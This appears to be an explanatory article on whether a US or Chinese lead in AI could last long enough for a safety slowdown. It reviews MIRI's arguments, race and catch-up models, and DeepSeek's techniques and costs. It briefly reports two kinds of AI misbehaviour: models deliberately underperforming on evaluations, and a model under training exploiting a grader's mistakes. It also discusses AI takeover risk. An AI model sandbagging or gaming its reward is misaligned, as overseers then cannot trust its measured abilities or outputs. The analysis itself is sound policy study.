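# DeepSeek, open-weight models and the US–China AI race: could anyone hold a lead long enough to slow down?

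## What did the pessimists expect about leads and coordination?

The AI race is the contest among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence. American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built most of the strongest systems. Chinese developers, the best known abroad being DeepSeek, have followed closely enough that many politicians now describe the race as one between the United States and China. The race matters for safety because many researchers think developers will at some point need to slow down, or stop for a while, to make sure they can control what they have built. A developer with a rival close behind may decide it can't risk slowing down.

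Years before DeepSeek became famous, some writers on AI risk expected competition to make slowing down difficult. The best known of these pessimists is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. He and his colleagues expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless development slows for longer than they think competition will allow. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

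### Leads, lags and takeoff

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. A lead at the frontier can be either a lag, the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now, or a capability gap, the current difference between them on some scale of ability. If progress speeds up, the capability gap can grow enormously even while the follower stays exactly six months behind.

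Before slowing down, a leading developer would want to know the catch-up time, which is how long its nearest rival would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing. A rival that can read the leader's papers, or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), may make the same progress faster than the leader did. It may also stall once the leader gives it nothing new to copy.

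If the catch-up time is eight months, the leader can stop advancing for eight months, spend them testing its system and fixing the faults it finds, and still be level with its rival at the end. If it stops for longer, someone else takes the lead, and they may be less careful. A lead is therefore attractive for safety because it gives the leader time for this work, and researchers have tried to model how many months the work would take.

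The value of a lead also depends on the speed of takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A fast takeoff takes days to months, while a slow one takes years and lets people watch the intermediate steps. The pessimists lean towards expecting a fast one. MIRI argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. Its example is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If the same happens in AI research, a three-month lead could give a developer an overwhelming advantage, whereas in a slow takeoff it might mean little more than a somewhat better product.

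A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Its developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or publish it as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot take back a model once it is published. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish weights, so a follower's progress can become available to people who could never have trained such a model themselves.

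### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

In June 2022 Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, listed 43 reasons he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to kill everyone. Items 4 to 7, on competition, build on item 3, which holds that humanity must get alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend) right on the first try with any system powerful enough to be deadly. Engineers normally learn from failures, but on this view the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

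Item 4 adds a deadline. Graphics processors, the chips on which developers train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them, so each year an actor needs a smaller share of the world's computing power to build a given system. Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argues, they would only delay the deadline, because weaker actors would keep gaining the means. Removing the deadline would require both hardware and software progress to stop completely worldwide. He also saw little prospect of the powerful actors holding back, because some large actors with many researchers and a great deal of computing power had leaders who openly scorned talk of AGI safety. His example was Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the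 company that is now Meta.

In the next item, he argues that a careful developer would not prevent disaster by building an AI weak enough to be safe. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is also very safe but does not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky therefore argues in item 6 for a "pivotal act": while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to do something large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example is to "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the world's graphics processors. He says that he does not advocate this, and that he chose it as a mild overestimate of the power needed because the acts he considers realistic are too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss. Alignment researchers also use the term more broadly for any act that decisively improves humanity's very long-run prospects,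 such as scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the copies ten thousand times faster to give them ample time to work on alignment.

According to item 7, no AI system could be weak enough to be safe yet able to stop every other project on Earth. Any system with that ability would be dangerous, so the leader would have to align a deadly system on the first try, before other projects build their own.

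The idea drew criticism early. *Pivotal Act Intentions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as having a team with safe AGI forcibly, even if nonviolently, shut down all other AGI projects. The essay argues that the case for this is flawed and that the idea harms the institutions that believe in it. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, dismissed item 4 as an answer to "a particular bad plan", that of simply deciding not to build AGI. He had a point, but three years later Yudkowsky himself was campaigning for an enforced version of that plan.

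"No actor could hold a lead long enough to slow down" is a reconstruction, not a sentence Yudkowsky writes in items 4 to 7. It combines his deadline with his view that alignment is very hard. In his 2022 argument, the leader is meant to use its lead to end the race rather than to be careful until everyone is ready. The rival he names is an American corporate laboratory. He does not mention China or any Chinese company in the argument, so the application to US–China competition came later.

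Yudkowsky's two years also begin only when somebody is able to destroy the world, and as far as anyone knows, nobody is yet. Measured lags between today's models therefore can't confirm or refute his figure. They are a decent proxy only if world-ending capability would spread roughly as ordinary capability does. It might spread more slowly if a government seized and classified the relevant work, or not at all if takeoff were fast enough for the first system to determine the outcome within weeks.

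### The restatement of 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a large online supplement. The book keeps the premise about competition more or less intact, though their colleagues put it most bluntly. MIRI writes in *The Problem*, a text that both men reviewed, that cautious projects may voluntarily halt but that this does nothing to stop incautious ones. MIRI's governance team applies the same reasoning to states in defending its draft of an international agreement. It argues that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on as before. Aaron Scher, a member of that team, said in his talk *What Would It Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that having American companies race ahead and beat China yields only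 "a couple months" for safety work.

*The Problem* says that aligning superintelligence could easily take multiple generations of researchers. If so, even a five-year lead would be too short. The pessimists disagree somewhat about how long leads last with people who want the United States to build a lead and then use it to slow down, but their deepest disagreement is probably about how long a lead would need to be. The record of how quickly rivals have caught up can't settle that question.

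*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page of the supplement, gives a further reason not to rely on a lead: developers do not know how to make an AI do what its operators intend, so it makes no difference who wins or how good their intentions are. The two authors are nearly as critical of a joint international project. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares it to a collaboration of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold any better together than alone. They argue that even a joint project would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time, and they doubt that its managers would keep refusing promising experiments for decades. By their account, the Chernobyl operators and the NASA managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* had each accepted three delays and could not face a fourth.

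That leaves a halt that covers everyone. *Resources for Chapter 13* calls it the only real path forward, and Yudkowsky told the New York Times, in a remark reported in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, that he would count the book a success only if it helped to bring about an effective treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* reaches the same conclusion by elimination. It finds unacceptable danger in a national American project to build superintelligence first, in a light-touch policy that leaves companies alone, and in a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. The national project would also require the government to measure its lead accurately, and evaluations are unreliable because a model may underperform on purpose and capabilities may improve faster than anyone can write new tests.

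The halt would turn the exception in item 4 into policy. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that only a worldwide stop to both hardware and software progress would lift the deadline, apparently without much hope of it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which he wrote with Soares, sketches how states might do it. As of 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips running for months, in buildings that satellites can spot and that draw as much power as a small city. Very few firms can make such chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and they rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A newcomer would probably need over a decade to replicate the supply chain. Governments could therefore monitor the chips, and they could also restrict the research. But better algorithms will let fewer and fewer chips pose a serious threat, and running a finished model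 takes much less hardware than training it, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the task gets harder every month.

The pessimists think international agreement is more achievable than their reputation might suggest. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that a government which understood the danger would have no reason to race, since it would be racing to its own death. It suggests that people who expect cheating are picturing leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It accepts military force against a state that insisted on going ahead. MIRI's governance team adds that a coalition could work without every country, provided that the United States and China, with their chips and laboratories, joined early. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the main obstacle is that world leaders do not yet realise the danger. They do not think monitoring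 could last forever, and they hope to use the time mainly for research into making human adults more intelligent.

### Four claims that evidence can test

The pessimists' expectation is too vague to judge as stated, but it contains four claims that can be compared with the record. Different facts would count for or against each one.

The pessimists expected leads to be short. Yudkowsky's own intervals run from six months to three years, so "short" should be read as roughly that range. The claim gains support if the nearest followers stay within about a year of the frontier on several independent measures, and more if they do so despite export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. A leader that stayed well over two years ahead of everyone else would count against it, and so would a lag that kept widening as developers handed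 more of their research to AI. Researchers can measure lags, but they can't observe how long a follower takes to catch up with a stopped leader until a leader stops. Many people who expected a slow takeoff also expected closely matched competitors, so short leads alone do not show that the pessimists' wider theory is right.

The pessimists mainly argue that a lone slowdown would be futile, though they allow that a cautious project might try one. Their account of competitive pressure, and of managers who cannot bear another delay, implies that leaders will mostly press on rather than use a lead for safety work, but this is an inference that goes beyond the texts. A leading developer would confirm it by cutting its testing short, or abandoning a promise to pause, and giving its rivals as the reason. The clearest evidence against it would be a leader that stopped advancing for a good part of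 its lead, at real commercial cost, and did safety work in the meantime. Holding back one product for a few weeks while training continued would be much weaker evidence, and a pause by a developer in fourth place would show almost nothing about how leaders use a lead.

One pessimistic claim is that rivals will not agree to slow down. Summits, hotlines and statements of shared concern don't contradict it, because they don't limit what anyone may build. A verifiable agreement to cap training or development would refute it, if there were signs that both sides were complying. A voluntary pledge among companies falls somewhere in between, depending on whether any of them gives up something it wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares predict agreement once leaders understand the danger, so the absence of a treaty is weaker evidence than it looks. It would be harder for them to explain a government that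 raced even though its leaders plainly believed that superintelligence might kill everyone.

The claim that capability spreads to ever weaker actors matters most for what a treaty could achieve. If it is true, even a perfect agreement among the strongest actors will eventually fail unless it also stops progress in chips and algorithms. We should also expect the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability to keep falling, and people with modest hardware to soon be running and altering models equal to the frontier of a year or two earlier. The claim would be in doubt if the computing power needed stopped falling, or if developers stopped publishing weights and the best open models fell steadily further behind. A small group that downloads a strong model can use it but gains no ability to advance the frontier. MIRI's plan for a halt depends on that ability staying, for now, with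 the few who own hundreds of thousands of chips.

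## How long a lead does a safe slowdown need?

Yudkowsky and MIRI reject the plan of using a lead to do safety work, but many other people in AI safety still take it seriously. Whether it could work depends on how many months the safety work needs and how many the lead provides. Nobody has measured either number, but several writers have tried to reason about them. Their work shows why a six-month lead might allow a year of safety work or less than five months of it.

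### The lead as a safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for the plan in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States to reach superintelligence before China, and he thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, but a lead of one or two months would not. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an outline on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI and thinks aligning them will be difficult but probably doable.

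Simple arithmetic shows why the margin matters so much to him. If the dangerous stretch takes a year at full speed and the follower learns nothing from the leader, a leader two years ahead could take three years over it and still finish level with a follower that never slowed down. A leader two months ahead could take only fourteen months, which is barely slower than full speed.

The same outline adds that American safety efforts will be mostly irrelevant if somebody steals the weights of an American AGI. A thief could catch up in roughly the time it takes to copy a file and find the hardware to run it on, so even a long lead gives a developer no margin against a rival that can do this.

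Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives a rough plan for a careful, imaginary AI developer called Magma. Magma scales up first, and later either lets AI systems carry on the scaling safely or coordinates a long pause with others. So Magma would do most of its slowing down late, when its own AI systems could help with the safety work.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gives the most specific numbers in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It argues that the United States could slow its own companies for a time even if China did nothing in return. The group puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because it thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The group thinks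 that a year, used wisely, would reduce the risk substantially.

The AI Futures Project's worked example runs from an "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes eighteen months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance might fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The figures are illustrative, and the project says it is highly uncertain about them. It calls the remaining risk enormous and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

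A year's lead may go unused. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, ranked plans in 2025 by both the political will behind them and the lead available, which don't have to go together. A company with a nine-month lead is no safer than one with no lead if it doesn't intend to use that time to slow down. A government that badly wants to slow down but has a rival close behind can do little without that rival's agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down domestically could provide at most a year or so, while an international agreement could provide years and possibly decades.

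A one-year lead might be enough if Aschenbrenner is right that the alignment work could take months, but it would be far too short if MIRI is right that the work could take generations. No experiment has settled which estimate is closer.

### Could the winner end the race?

If the leader uses its lead to finish a safe system and a careless rival finishes an unsafe one two months later, the slowdown may have achieved very little. Plans that rely on a lead therefore tend to depend also on what the leader has the power to do afterwards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an edge in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Yudkowsky's pivotal act is one thing a developer might do with such an edge.

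Bostrom looked to earlier technology races to gauge how far apart competitors usually are. The United States tested a fission bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lag of about four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States followed with its own satellite within four months. A four-month lead would be decisive if an AI takeoff lasted weeks, but perhaps not if it lasted several years.

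A fast takeoff makes a careful leader's lead decisive but leaves almost no time for safety work between the first alarming system and the last. A slow takeoff gives the leader time and intermediate systems to study, but a rival keeps pace for most of it. The plan to slow down works best if takeoff speed is somewhere in between, or if the leader can stop just before a fast takeoff begins, which requires knowing where that point is.

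Some writers doubt that any country could gain such an advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that an AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build one soon enough to justify the effort, and he doubts the second. He points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants, with stone-age technology, have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a weak comparison because no industrial state has much to gain from subduing it, which Mateusz partly concedes. The wars are better evidence that a country much more powerful than its opponent can't always impose its will without unacceptable losses.

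*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports similar doubts among scholars of international relations. One fear is that superintelligence could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against superintelligence, and others think that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues add that the fear alone is dangerous, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may strike first in a crisis, even if that expectation is wrong. A leader that paused to make its superintelligence safe, intending to dominate afterwards, would give its rivals a strong reason to act before the pause ended.

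### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to calculate how much safety a lead allows. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so every precaution slows a team down.

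If the winner took a share s of the possible precautions, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A winner that took 30 percent of the precautions causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. Only the winner's precautions matter, because a team that loses never switches its AI on.

How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's perfectly safe AI is as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. It suggests that real teams might reach this equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

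The easiest version to solve is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster has become more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

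s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Take µ = 1 and two teams that detest each other, with e = 1. Each settles at s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams the figure is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the danger disappears.

The version in which every team knows every other team's capability bears most directly on the value of a lead. Here the strongest team always wins, and the only uncertainty is how careful it can afford to be. Call its lead over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with roughly that probability. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

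s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1. This is the lead as a safety margin, written as a formula. A lead of 1 is equal to all the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, it can afford a safety level of only 0.3. At half the enmity, the same lead buys 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 percent. So the model gives no single length of lead that is enough. It depends on how badly the runner-up wants to stop the leader winning.

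The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the case µ = 2, where the possible spread in capability is twice what a team could gain by abandoning precautions. Each figure is the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
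| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell when a risk is worth taking. It is usually most dangerous when every team knows every team's capability, since a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for all teams to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own.

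Governments still have reason to measure the gap between American and Chinese models because, unlike the teams in this model, they can negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They suggest lowering enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a more recent model of races between nations by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who examine how the risk depends on uncertainty about capabilities and on how decisive winning would be.

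The 2013 model leaves out time and copying, both of which matter a great deal here. In the model, a lead is an amount of capability, not a number of months. The model also assumes that nothing the leader does helps the follower, although real followers copy the leader.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes both in his model. He built it mainly to study agreements between rivals, but part of it concerns a leader that halts alone. The model's capability scale runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader crosses the scale in eighteen months. The follower starts six months behind, slightly below 0.

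The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the frontier. Each month it closes a share, δ, of the remaining gap, so it helps the follower most when the leader is far ahead. Once the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as it catches up, and it has to close the last part of the gap mostly by its own efforts.

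A simplified version makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that the follower's own research adds a constant amount, a, every month. The gap at the moment of the halt is G. The gap then shrinks by a + δG each month at first, and more slowly as G falls. Solving for the time at which it reaches zero gives

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In Gan's calibration G is 0.0585 and δ is about 0.106 per month. The follower's own research starts at about 0.0014 per month, which is his research parameter adjusted for the follower's lower starting capability. At the moment of the halt, then, the follower gains 0.0014 from research and 0.0062 from diffusion. If it could keep up that pace, it would close the gap in just under eight months. But diffusion fades. After six months the follower has closed 58 percent of the gap, and after twelve months 88 percent. The last 12 percent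 takes another four months, so T comes to about 16 months.

Gan's full equation gives 12 months because it assumes the follower's research speeds up. The follower's computing power grows fast enough to double its research capacity every year, and better models make its research more productive.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's calculation, not a finding. He took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters gave both numbers as judgments, without a derivation. He then solved for the values of δ and the follower's own research that would produce them. For both judgments to be right, diffusion would have to supply about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what any country can do.

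The equation is more useful for showing how catch-up time depends on the kind of rival. In every row of the next table, the follower is six months behind.

| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Its own research speed relative to the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

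The last row shows a follower with as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion. It catches up in less time than its lag because it was already gaining before the halt. If it could also copy the leader, it would need less than 4.4 months.

A follower that depends on copying is therefore the least threatening kind for a leader that wants to stop, because it slows down when the leader does, while a follower with its own ideas and chips keeps advancing. Measuring the lag doesn't show which kind a follower is, because both may be six months behind today. Gan's baseline is at the reassuring end of the range because its follower does only as much original research as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power. Anyone who thinks Chinese developers do more than that should expect them to catch up in less than a year.

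A government could try to lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's model, the follower takes 13.5 months to catch up if its own research speed is cut by a quarter, and 13.3 months if its research capacity grows half as fast. He treats both as rough stand-ins for restrictions on hardware. Halving diffusion, his stand-in for better protection of algorithms, gives 14.9 months. He does not model the difficulty or cost of any of these measures, so the figures don't show that security is more cost-effective than export controls. They do suggest that measures of this size would add months, not years, to the margin.

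The AI Futures Project also argues that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once. If they slowed down while rapidly improving their security, the United States could end up with a larger lead at the level of AI capability where a lead matters most.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's baseline, the follower never overtakes as long as the leader spends at least about 0.86 percent of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But the gap keeps narrowing, which leaves the leader less time if it later needs to stop completely.

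### What a year would buy

Gan also estimates, again from assumed inputs, how much such a halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If both countries race at full speed, his model gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader halts for the full twelve months and moves its research computing power into safety work, the chance falls to 29 percent. If it halts for the same time but uses all its computing power to serve customers, the chance is 71 percent. In the model, most of the benefit therefore comes from the safety research done during the halt.

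These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that a year of it at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. He chose that figure so that a year's pause would reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40 percent estimate, so the year's benefit, like its length, is an assumption. On MIRI's view, a year of research would barely reduce the danger, so the halt would be worth little. Even on Gan's optimistic assumption about research, a year is worth less if takeoff is slower. When the leader needs thirty-six months at full speed to cross the scale, the follower still catches a halted leader in about twelve months, but the best-timed halt leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

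People also disagree about when to use the lead. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down most towards the end of takeoff, when each step is more dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with the safety work. Gan simulated two of the measures it discusses, a cap on monthly risk and a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. Both make the leader safer if it has no rival. If a rival is racing, however, the cap raises the chance of global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and the rule raises it to 87 percent. This is because both measures slow the leader mainly near the end, which lets the follower catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. A steadier slowdown, with 5 percent of computing power for capability and 25 percent for safety throughout, results in a 41 percent chance of catastrophe.

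The AI Futures Project has a partial answer, because it expects the United States to speed up again if China is about to take the lead. The rules in Gan's simulation don't allow for that. But the US government would have to notice in time and loosen its safety rules when it has the most reason to keep them.

The largest assumption behind the 29 percent figure is that the danger from the second country ends once the first reaches the top of the scale, for instance because the winner intervenes to stop the follower. Gan acknowledges that this is an assumption, not a result. If the follower completes its own takeoff, an unrestrained race has a 99 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the twelve-month halt reduces that only to 94 percent. Almost all the benefit of the leader's caution therefore depends on the leader gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or something close to one.

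The other way to lower that figure is for the follower to become more careful. If the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's normally is, the figure falls from 94 percent to 62 percent. If the follower instead keeps its ordinary safety programme and adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the figure falls to 47 percent. A leader that cannot stop its rival would therefore have good reason to share its safety research.

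## How did DeepSeek and other Chinese developers catch up?

In Gan's model, how long a leader stays ahead after halting depends on how much its follower relies on copying. Chinese developers have both copied and invented. They have also trained on American chips that they bought or rented, and perhaps on smuggled ones. The contributions of copying, invention and chips are clearest for DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes unusually detailed technical reports.

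### From V2 to V4.1

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. In May 2024 it released V2, a language model with two new cost-saving designs. It kept both for V3, which it released that December, and in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) it credits V2 with having proved them. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 does. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI, then lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?*

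DeepSeek's next major model took fifteen months. The company released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its reasoning performance was about three to six months behind the frontier. V4.1 Flash followed on 10 September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). Later that month, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

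| Model | Release | Parameters | Parameters in use for each token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |
| V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion memory module | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 45 trillion |

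A token is a word or part of a word. The figures in the fourth column have grown far more slowly than those in the third, which is a large part of why these models are cheap.

Other Chinese companies soon matched DeepSeek. In its V4 report, DeepSeek put its strongest model level with Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.1, from Z.ai. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) lists later releases: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index shortly after its release and ninth by mid-September. The phone maker Xiaomi also publishes the MiMo family of open-weight models. Since several companies reached similar results within months of one another, the main ingredients were probably available to all of them, and DeepSeek's talent can't be the whole explanation.

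### What made V3 and R1 cheap

V3 saves most by doing less arithmetic for each token. Much of the model consists of small networks known as experts. Each layer that uses them has 256, and for every token the model scores them all, runs the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Each of these layers also has one more expert that runs for every token. V3 therefore uses only 5.5 percent of its parameters on any one token. Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from the same year, uses all 405 billion of its parameters, so it does roughly eleven times as much arithmetic per token.

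In sparse models of this kind, a few experts may attract most of the tokens, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a small positive or negative adjustment that affects only which eight experts the model picks. After every training step, the system lowers this adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

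The next saving is in memory. To write a new token, a language model consults stored records of every earlier token, called keys and values, and with a long document these can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores one short vector, c, for each token in each layer and rebuilds the keys and values from it:

c = W₁h,  keys = W₂c,  values = W₃c

Here h is the layer's full description of the token, and the W's are matrices that the model learns in training. The model also stores a small extra key that records the token's position. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this method cuts the stored memory by up to 93.3 percent. DeepSeek has since reduced it further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the main store as 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. At that size, a million-token document would take about 0.9 gigabytes instead of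 390. These savings matter more for running a model than for training it.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Halving the bits halves the memory needed to store each number and can double the speed on suitable chips, but rounding errors may spoil a long training run. DeepSeek says V3 was the first demonstration that the method works at very large scale. Its engineers also had the chips exchange data while calculating, so that they spent little time waiting. This was especially useful on DeepSeek's Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American rules.

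R1 added a cheap way to teach reasoning, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model attempts each question 16 times. A simple program checks whether each final answer is right, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code that the model wrote, and also checks that the answer is in the required format. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

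A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Because the attempts are scored against each other, DeepSeek does not need to train a second large model to judge progress, which an older method requires. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because it found that a model under heavy training learns to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

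DeepSeek first applied this to V3's base model without showing it any worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand example answers, more conventional training and a second round of reinforcement learning. The method is strongest where a program can check the answer, which includes much of mathematics and coding but not judging whether a policy is wise.

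### What the reported costs leave out

The famous $5.6 million figure is for V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours, nearly all of them for the main training run, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated plainly that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips and the development of V2.

DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper with a figure of about $294,000. That covers turning V3's base model into R1, and adding the cost of training V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. Business Today repeats the common claim that R1 alone cost $6 million, which seems to be V3's cost misattributed to R1.

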